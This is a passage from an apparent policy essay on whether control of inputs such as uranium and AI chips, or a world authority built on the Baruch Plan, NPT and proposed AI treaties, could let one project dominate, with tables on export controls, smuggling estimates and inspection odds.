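| Share of supply | *f* = 0.2 | *f* = 2 | *f* = 5 |
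|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A project that wants to dominate may prefer to cut its rivals off, which leaves them with whatever the outsiders can make. If the shortage doubles the price, outside output rises by only about 15% when *f* is 0.2, but it quadruples when *f* is 2. The value of *f* is low at first and grows with time, because a new mine or factory takes years to build. It is also much higher if the buyer is a government that doesn't care what the input costs.

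Stockpiles also limit what a cutoff can do. If a replacement for the input takes *R* months to build and a rival has *B* months' supply in store, cutting the rival off stops its work for at most *R* − *B* months.

### The attempt to corner uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the world's uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, chaired it. According to the Nuclear Museum, a secret intelligence operation called Murray Hill surveyed the world's ore, and the project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. Groves had deposited $37.5 million for the Trust by 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. In 1944 the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes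 of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo.

By the end of 1945 the Trust seemed close to its goal. In a secret letter of 3 December, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) estimated how much of the supply the Trust's member and partner countries controlled.

| Supply | Share controlled |
|---|---|
| Uranium from countries already producing it | 97% |
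| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined commercially | 60% |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost is ignored | 35% |
| Thorium | About 65% |

Groves thought Soviet ore was far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". In 1945 he told American officials that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, although leading scientists on the project expected three to five. Even in 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953.

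Groves was roughly right about the Soviet Union's initial uranium supply. The country had no significant uranium mines and had not located any promising deposits when Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*. But in 1945 Soviet specialists in occupied Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of about 100 tonnes of uranium and thorium. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reckoned the find saved about a year. The Soviet Union then reopened old mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia, using conscripts and forced labour, and developed deposits in Central Asia. Groves's letter had named China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as places where new uranium might turn up, but not Saxony or Czechoslovakia. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

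The 97% figure measured what miners were producing at ordinary prices. A government that thought its survival was at stake ignored the price, so the 35% figure was a better guide to what it could get. A shortage of uranium does seem to have delayed the first Soviet reactors, but much of the delay came from the Soviet Union's poor start in finding ore, which had nothing to do with the Trust. The Trust's purchases can therefore have caused only part of the four-year lag.

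The partners also quarrelled. In 1946 Congress stopped American officials from sharing most atomic secrets with Britain, which still had a claim to half of the Congo's ore. By 1948 the United States was short of ore and offered Britain some technical information in return for most of the supply. A leader that needs partners to control an input may have to share with them the knowledge it is trying to keep to itself. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed giving an international authority control of the ore, but this would have needed Soviet consent.

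### How Europe replaced American enrichment and rockets

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope that keeps a reactor running, and most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%. Through the 1960s, the United States was almost the only country outside the communist bloc that enriched uranium for other countries' power stations. Its contracts required inspections and gave it a say in what customers did with the used fuel.

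Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to build enrichment plants together. Their company, Urenco, used centrifuges instead of the American diffusion process. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission began asking customers to commit to fixed purchases about eight years ahead, and in 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked. France had meanwhile formed another company, Eurodif, with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. Eurodif's large diffusion plant opened in 1979.

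The United States therefore lost its position partly because of the conditions it set and partly because customers could no longer rely on it to deliver, and it never regained that position. The last of its old government-built plants closed in 2013, leaving Urenco's plant in New Mexico as the country's only commercial enrichment plant. Russia now has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity.

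Europe's independence also spread the technology, because each new supplier is another place from which knowledge can leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan used them to make material for nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

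Rockets were another input that rivals needed. France and West Germany designed two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie, to fly on a European rocket, Europa. But Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. NASA agreed to launch the satellites instead, on condition that they remain experimental and not carry commercial traffic in competition with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation in which the United States had the largest say. It launched them in 1974 and 1975.

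European ministers approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973, and it first flew in December 1979. By the mid-1980s its operator was winning about half of the world's commercial launches. France had wanted its own rocket long before Symphonie, but the American condition made it much easier to persuade partners who had thought an American launch would be cheaper and safer. The condition protected Intelsat from two small satellites, but it also helped create a competitor to the whole American launch industry.

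In all these cases, the replacement took four to ten years. That delay was a nuisance for a uranium supplier or a satellite operator, but at the present pace of AI, the time horizon doubles about 13 times in four years. A chokepoint that eventually fails could still hold long enough to matter, unless AI also speeds up building the replacement.

### Who controls AI chips

AI chips depend on several near-monopolies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and has about 85% of the market for AI chips in data centres, according to WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data. TSMC in Taiwan makes them. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply this memory. An Epoch AI study of whether the Chinese company Huawei can catch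 up with Nvidia by 2030 compares China's alternatives.

| Layer | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei's best chip of 2026 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 of 2022 |
| Manufacture | TSMC | SMIC fits half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and others are about two generations behind |
| Advanced lithography | ASML | A Chinese machine is unlikely before 2030 |

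This passes the chokepoint test better than uranium did, because the shares are high at every layer and a buyer who replaces one supplier still needs the others. However, a developer can partly make up for a lack of strong chips by connecting many weak ones, as Huawei does in a system that links 384 of them, though this uses more power and equipment.

No single party controls every layer of the chip supply chain. American law covers foreign products made with American technology or software, but in practice the United States needs the Dutch government's help to restrict ASML. No AI developer controls the chain either. Google designs its own chips, but it relies on TSMC to make them and on other companies for memory.

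### American export controls, 2019–2026

The United States first applied its controls to one company, then gradually extended them to chips, the machines that make them, memory and finally rented computers. It also reversed its decisions several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Huawei goes on a list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology |
| 2020 | New rules stop TSMC from making Huawei's advanced chips |
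| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to send China advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing; a new administration announces in May that it won't enforce it |
| April–July 2025 | The H20, another weakened Nvidia chip, needs a licence, and then the government relents |
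| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Exporters need licences for chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |

Each weakened chip gave Chinese buyers something to use while their own industry grew. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

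Some of the reversals show China's own bargaining power. A state that restricts a rival's access to one input has to be ready for the rival to restrict another in return. China produces most of the world's rare-earth magnets and cut off exports to the United States in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that resuming Nvidia's sales was necessary to restart those shipments. Another rule, which would have extended the controls to companies owned by listed Chinese firms, has been on hold since a trade truce in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

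By late 2026 the US and China were both limiting the flow of AI chips into China. According to a congressional committee, companies asked to export 3.4 million advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved 879,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*). But few of these chips had arrived. The first H200s reached China only in August, under case-by-case Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November about 600,000 chips were still in Hong Kong because Beijing would not admit them in bulk (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

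The new American rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits by renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

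### Smuggled chips, rented computers and Chinese substitutes

Chinese developers have obtained computing power outside the licensing system in several ways. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equal to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations alone account for almost 300,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China.

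Nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators have found. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, and compares the resulting estimate with a second one based on the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, though both methods depend on scattered press reports.

Newer trade data suggest that smuggling has continued on a large scale. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, if each needs around 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are also 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of that gap does not come from smuggling, since China records where a server was made and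 Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and many of the servers contain no AI chips. But servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is hard to explain unless most of them were AI servers.

Smuggling adds about 50 to 100 percent to the manufacturer's price of a chip, whereas smuggling a cotton mill out of Britain in the nineteenth century added about 25 percent to its cost. So the chip controls are much better enforced than Britain's machinery ban was, but buyers who can afford the premium can still get chips.

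Renting was easier because it was generally legal before November 2026. Estimates of China's AI computing power therefore depend on what they include.

| Source | What it counts | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, except smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* | Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, including chips made there | About 10% |
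| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | Everything Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad | About 14% |

The last figure comes from an estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) out of 20 million. The United States has 72% of the total by the measure that gives China 10%.

The new rule has already had some effect on renting. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. But they note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

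China's own chips are the most important substitute in the long run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are slower, they would equal only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Half of its chips for 2026 use a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in quantity. About a third use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes that year would raise it to only about 11%. After that, weak chips become the larger problem, since SMIC can't buy the machines it needs to make denser ones.

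This forecast supports the controls, but it assumes that foreign suppliers will keep refusing to sell to China and that Chinese lithography won't suddenly improve. Groves's forecast rested on similar assumptions about mining. Epoch AI has much better data on Chinese factories than Groves had on Soviet ore, and a lithography machine is much harder to improvise than a mine, so the comparison justifies caution about the newer forecast but not disbelief.

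### Whether the controls widened the gap or closed it

Nvidia had 90% of China's market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. By 2025, according to WireScreen, 41% of the chips in AI servers shipped in China were Chinese, which left 59% for foreign suppliers. This is almost exactly the fall from 90% to 60% in the earlier example of the markup formula. If *e* is 1 and *f* is 2, foreign suppliers as a group could charge four times their cost before the controls, but only about one and a half times by 2025. The controls limited what China could buy, but they also greatly reduced foreign suppliers' commercial power there.

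Chinese chipmakers' share of chips sold overstates how far China has replaced foreign chips, because their chips are less powerful. Of 22 notable AI models built in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed one of DeepSeek's models. The country has become less dependent on foreign chips, but Epoch AI reports that China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen over time.

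Demand for American chips is further evidence that the controls limit Chinese developers. If the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to export were each as fast as an H100, together they would have almost four times the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Some companies probably asked for more than they needed, expecting a partial refusal. Even so, Chinese developers would clearly use many more American chips if both governments let them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues on similar grounds that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay.

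Critics of the controls would reply that the controls made chip independence a national goal for China. China had been subsidising chipmakers since at least 2014, so it would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. But in late 2025 its regulators began refusing chips that America was willing to sell. IFP, an American think tank, reported that they banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote Chinese ones. The 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Beijing is accepting slower AI development now so that nobody can cut off its supply later. France and West Germany made a similar choice about rockets, though they gave up less in the meantime.

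The controls' effect on the models is harder to see. Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average, although China has perhaps a tenth of the computing power. Distillation and rented chips probably explain part of why the lag is so short, and it might have been shorter still without the controls. But if limits on chips were enough to produce dominance, the lag should have grown by now, and it hasn't clearly done so. This may change as AI does more of the research, because chips will then determine how many researchers a developer has as well as how large a model it can train.

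The controls also don't restrict American rivals. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and several competing developers rent from them. One project could dominate through control of chips only if Nvidia, the cloud companies or the American government also rationed chips within the United States.

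A falling price for smuggled chips in China, without any loosening of the rules, would be an early sign that the controls were failing. So would a rapid increase in Chinese high-bandwidth memory, or a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips. If Beijing suddenly let the H200s in, that would suggest the controls were working, because it would mean that waiting for Huawei had become too damaging.

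### Cartels of supplying states

Since several countries share the chip supply chain, restricting it for long takes an agreement among governments. An outsider that faces such an agreement can accept the suppliers' terms or build its own industry. Let *A* be the value of access on those terms, *V* the value of independence, *p* the chance of achieving it and *C* the cost of trying. The outsider accepts if

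*A* ≥ *pV* − *C*.

If independence is worth 100 (*V*), costs 20 (*C*) and has an even chance of success (*p*), a rival will accept the terms only if they are worth at least 30 to it (*A*). Refusing to sell key inputs makes acceptance more likely because it lowers *p* and raises *C*. But harsh terms lower *A*, and being at the supplier's mercy raises *V*, which makes acceptance less likely. The condition on Symphonie both lowered *A* and raised *V*.

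The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the longest-running cartel of this kind. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting the following year. The group now has 48 members, which agree on lists of nuclear goods and on conditions for selling them. Countries outside the group can buy reactors and fuel, but they generally have to accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites, and they will find it very hard to buy enrichment technology.

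Those terms are good enough that most countries with nuclear power have never tried to enrich uranium. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran did anyway, with help from Khan's network. The group can't punish its members, and each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. China has kept building reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept full inspection, and in 2008 the members exempted India from the full inspection requirement at America's urging. The group has slowed the spread of dangerous technology, but it hasn't made any country dominant. Russia, France, China, South Korea and the United States still compete to sell reactors.

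Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed something similar for AI in "Chips for Peace" (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Under his plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and use their control of chips to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Non-members could join later by accepting the same obligations, but until then they would have trouble getting chips.

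Amodei's "entente", from the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), is more openly about winning. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, advance quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of powerful AI to countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, it would eventually offer its most isolated adversaries the same benefits if they stopped competing.

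In the inequality, Amodei relies on making *A* very large, since powerful AI might cure diseases and make poor countries rich. That could easily be enough to persuade a small country without a chip industry. It is much less likely to persuade China, which has a better chance of succeeding alone and would be giving up its military position as well as a market. China might also doubt that the coalition would keep its promise once it no longer had a rival. The offer would be more believable if the coalition started sharing benefits before it was far ahead, although this would reduce its lead.

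Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies in their paper for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND. They argue that ordinary arms control won't work for AI because civilian and military systems look the same, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. The cartel would instead enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win better-paid government contracts, get help with the costs of complying and keep access to rich markets.

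| Arrangement | What outsiders lose | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Enrichment technology, and most nuclear trade if they refuse inspection | Reactors and fuel under inspection, without joining |
| Chips for Peace | Advanced chips | A share of AI's benefits, and membership if they accept the rules |
| Amodei's entente | Chips, chipmaking equipment and military parity | AI's benefits, if they support the coalition or stop competing with it |
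| Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel | Access to the members' markets | Access to those markets, if they meet the standards |

Vaynman and Volpe's cartel would do little to preserve a lead, since a follower could meet its standards and keep catching up. The other two AI proposals would hold outsiders back, but each member would still have its own developers and its own reasons to sell to outsiders. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, for example, so refusing to sell machines to China costs the Dutch far more than it costs most of their allies. If the coalition's chips went mainly to one American project, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would be giving up sales only to become dependent on that project. They would probably want a share of it or a say in running it, and could stop supplying it if they got neither.

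## What powers a world government would need

A coalition that controls uranium or chips lasts only as long as its members keep refusing to sell. A strong world government would not depend on their voluntary cooperation. This section describes the powers it would need and how close any real or proposed institution has come to having them.

### Six powers

A state could get around a world authority's rules in several ways to help its own developer catch up with the project the authority favours. The authority would need a power to block each of these ways.

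| Power | How a rival gets through without it |
|---|---|
| Know of every serious project | It works in secret |
| Forbid those projects | It works openly and breaks no rule |
| Inspect without consent | Its government turns the inspectors away |
| Punish without a veto | Its government or an ally blocks the penalty |
| Prevent exit | Its government leaves the agreement and carries on legally |
| Control the favoured project | One member takes the project over, or the project stops obeying |

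An authority that only wants to stop dangerous work doesn't need the last power, because it has no project of its own. It needs all the others, and a state that can escape one of them doesn't need to escape the rest. If each of the six powers independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be only 53%.

A world government would find it harder to know of every project with some technologies than with others. The Manhattan Project filled whole towns, but a data centre that trains AI can look from outside much like one that streams films.

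### The Baruch Plan

The American government drew up the most detailed plan for such an authority in 1946, when it was the only government with atomic bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a proposal, and completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that March.

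The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail. Reactors and enrichment plants can serve power stations or bombs, so if states owned them, inspectors would have to prove what each state intended to do with the output. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to produce bomb material. States could do safer work under licence, such as research with small amounts of radioactive material. Any enrichment plant outside the Authority would then break the rules, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who fell behind the science would not know what to look for.

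A member country might still seize the Authority's property. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could do the same. They expected about a year's warning before seized plants could produce a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. He opened by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. Acheson had opposed the veto demand because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules, so the demand would offend the Soviet Union and gain little.

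As written, the Baruch Plan included nearly every power in the table. It would also have created a single dominant project by giving one organisation a legal monopoly on making nuclear material. No government has proposed anything closer to Hanson's condition.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

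The Soviet Union objected to Baruch's version for several reasons. Most countries on the Authority's board would have been friendly to the United States, and the Authority could have decided how much nuclear power the Soviet Union was allowed and where. Inspectors would have travelled freely in a closed country and seen its military sites. Worst of all, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its ore and its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and American scientists would have kept their knowledge even after those bombs were given up. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspection of national plants, but it never accepted international ownership or the loss of its veto.

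The UN commission approved the main American proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had been growing since early 1945, their interests conflicted around the world, and they expected very different things from an agreement. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had of reaching one. Some supporters of international control had backed it cynically. Groves also believed the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, which probably made agreement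 less likely, because a country that expects a long lead has little reason to share it.

A follower has most reason to refuse a world authority when the authority would make the leader's advantage permanent. In terms of the earlier inequality for joining a supplier cartel, the Soviet Union had a high chance of achieving independence (*p*) and valued it enormously (*V*), so it would have accepted almost no terms. China is in a similar position in AI today.

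Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into one case, and list ways AI differs. Private companies lead its development, and rivals can check each other's nuclear work more easily than their AI work. Nuclear weapons also stop adding much strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, and nobody has found a similar plateau for AI. A state that is behind could therefore accept fewer bombs more easily than permanently weaker AI. But the great powers know far more about each other than they did in 1946.

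### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

The weaker system that followed rests on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

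In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Israel probably had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first bomb since, and South Africa later dismantled its six. The treaty is not the only reason so few did. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and some countries found the cost too high. Kennedy may also have chosen an alarming number, because he was arguing for a test ban at the time. Still, a system with limited powers has kept the count far below what he feared.

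Inspectors who see only what a government declares can miss what it hides, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected its known nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it on a site they had been visiting for years. By then they could search almost anywhere without Iraq's consent, but only because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had made this access a condition of the ceasefire. The IAEA has since offered states an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to sign it.

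The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives no one the power to stop a member from leaving, as North Korea showed. North Korea joined in 1985. In the early 1990s inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused, gave notice that it was leaving, and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. It left in 2003, though many members don't recognise the withdrawal, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

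The treaty has therefore held back most of the states that were only mildly tempted to build weapons, but few of those that were determined to. It also did not make any one project dominant, because it let five states keep their weapons and their own laboratories.

### What inspectors can and cannot find

Suppose that 1% of the sites on an official list are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit sites at random. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat after *n* visits if

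1 − 0.99^*n* ≥ 0.95,

which gives *n* = 299. This assumes a very long list and inspectors who always recognise a violation. The next table changes those assumptions. The list of 700 sites is about the number of declared nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors.

| Situation | Visits needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% of a very long list is cheating | 299 |
| Same, but a visit exposes a cheat only half the time | 598 |
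| 7 of 700 listed sites are cheating | 243 |
| The cheating site isn't on the list | No number is enough |

More visits to declared sites would not have found Iraq's secret programme. An authority needs satellite pictures, intercepted messages, purchase records and informers to learn where else to look, and then a right to go there.

Inspectors also need equipment that both sides trust. Assadi gives an example from the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. That year, entrants wrote software for checking dismantled warheads. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could have handed over fakes and kept its real warheads.

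### Designs for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the nearest AI equivalent of the Baruch Plan. An international consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI above a fixed amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs, and would later track chips and deny them to outsiders and to members that broke the rules.

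MAGIC would be dominant but slow. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and build stronger ones only after proving those safe. Its staff would work isolated from the internet and could go to prison for leaking. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that one laboratory might innovate less than many, and would accept up to about ten coordinated laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would make MAGIC less of a single project. They don't address whether states would agree to the ban or exactly how to enforce it, and disagreement on those points defeated the Baruch Plan. *Taking control* (2023) goes a little further on enforcement by giving the consortium the task of preventing illegal development elsewhere.

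Other designs would stop every project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient or more capable, and offer asylum to people who report violations.

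Finding the chips would be a huge job. At full use, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. But Epoch AI estimates that China's smuggled chips amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents. If only 1% of those escaped the register and somebody connected them, they could finish a banned run in under two days. The limit is well below the amount of computing that leading developers use, which gives the authority a margin of safety but also means that cheaters need fewer chips or less time to break it.

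The draft would constrain small states much more than the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council. The Council acts only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Council could also order no more than 20 of these special inspections a year in any one country. If sites were chosen at random and 1% of them had violations, 20 inspections would have an 18% chance of finding at least one, so inspectors would need good tips from intelligence agencies.

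A member with credible evidence of a violation could punish the violator on its own through "Protective Actions", ranging from sabotage to air strikes, and the Council would review them afterwards. No veto could stop these actions in advance, but a weak state could hardly use them against a nuclear power.

A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its chips first, and the others could still attack its data centres. Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to stop a state from leaving. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

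*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Finke assumes that members can't shut down each other's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. If the parties couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions for resuming, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw with four months' notice, because members would want to respond before an outsider overtook them. The fastest builder of a frontier data centre finished one in about four months.

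| Arrangement | Who may do the restricted work | Who can block enforcement | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | One international authority | Nobody could veto penalties | Never settled |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five recognised nuclear states | Any state can turn inspectors away, and five can veto UN sanctions | Three months' notice |
| MAGIC | One consortium | Left for states to work out | Outsiders lose access to chips |
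| Scher and colleagues' draft | Nobody for now | The United States or China can veto special inspections | 12 months' notice, without its chips |
| Finke's proposal | Nobody until the parties agree on conditions | Members rely mostly on reputation | Four months' notice |

Only the Baruch Plan and MAGIC create a single project. Scher and colleagues' treaty would erase the American lead, which they list among its drawbacks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

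A treaty that stops everyone could still turn into one that favours a single project. Like Scher and colleagues, Finke lists a global AI project among the possible conditions for relaxing the limits. But Finke doubts that states would create one, because this would take perhaps unprecedented coordination and the project could become more powerful than any of its members. A state whose participation was required for relaxing the limits could also keep them in force by staying out.

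### A limit that has to keep falling

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker every year, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need a thirty-sixth as much in two years, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP to restrict developers equally.

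*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how each rate would affect Scher and colleagues' limits if their ban on research failed.

| Efficiency gain per year | How far the limit must fall in two years | Time until an unmonitored run (10^22) matches a banned one today (10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.6 years |
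| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 1.1 years |

At the middle rate, small groups of chips also become dangerous. The 16 H100s that anyone could own without inspection would at first need two years to complete a banned training run. Two years later, they could train an equally capable model in about 20 days. The authority would then have to search offices and private homes as well as data centres.

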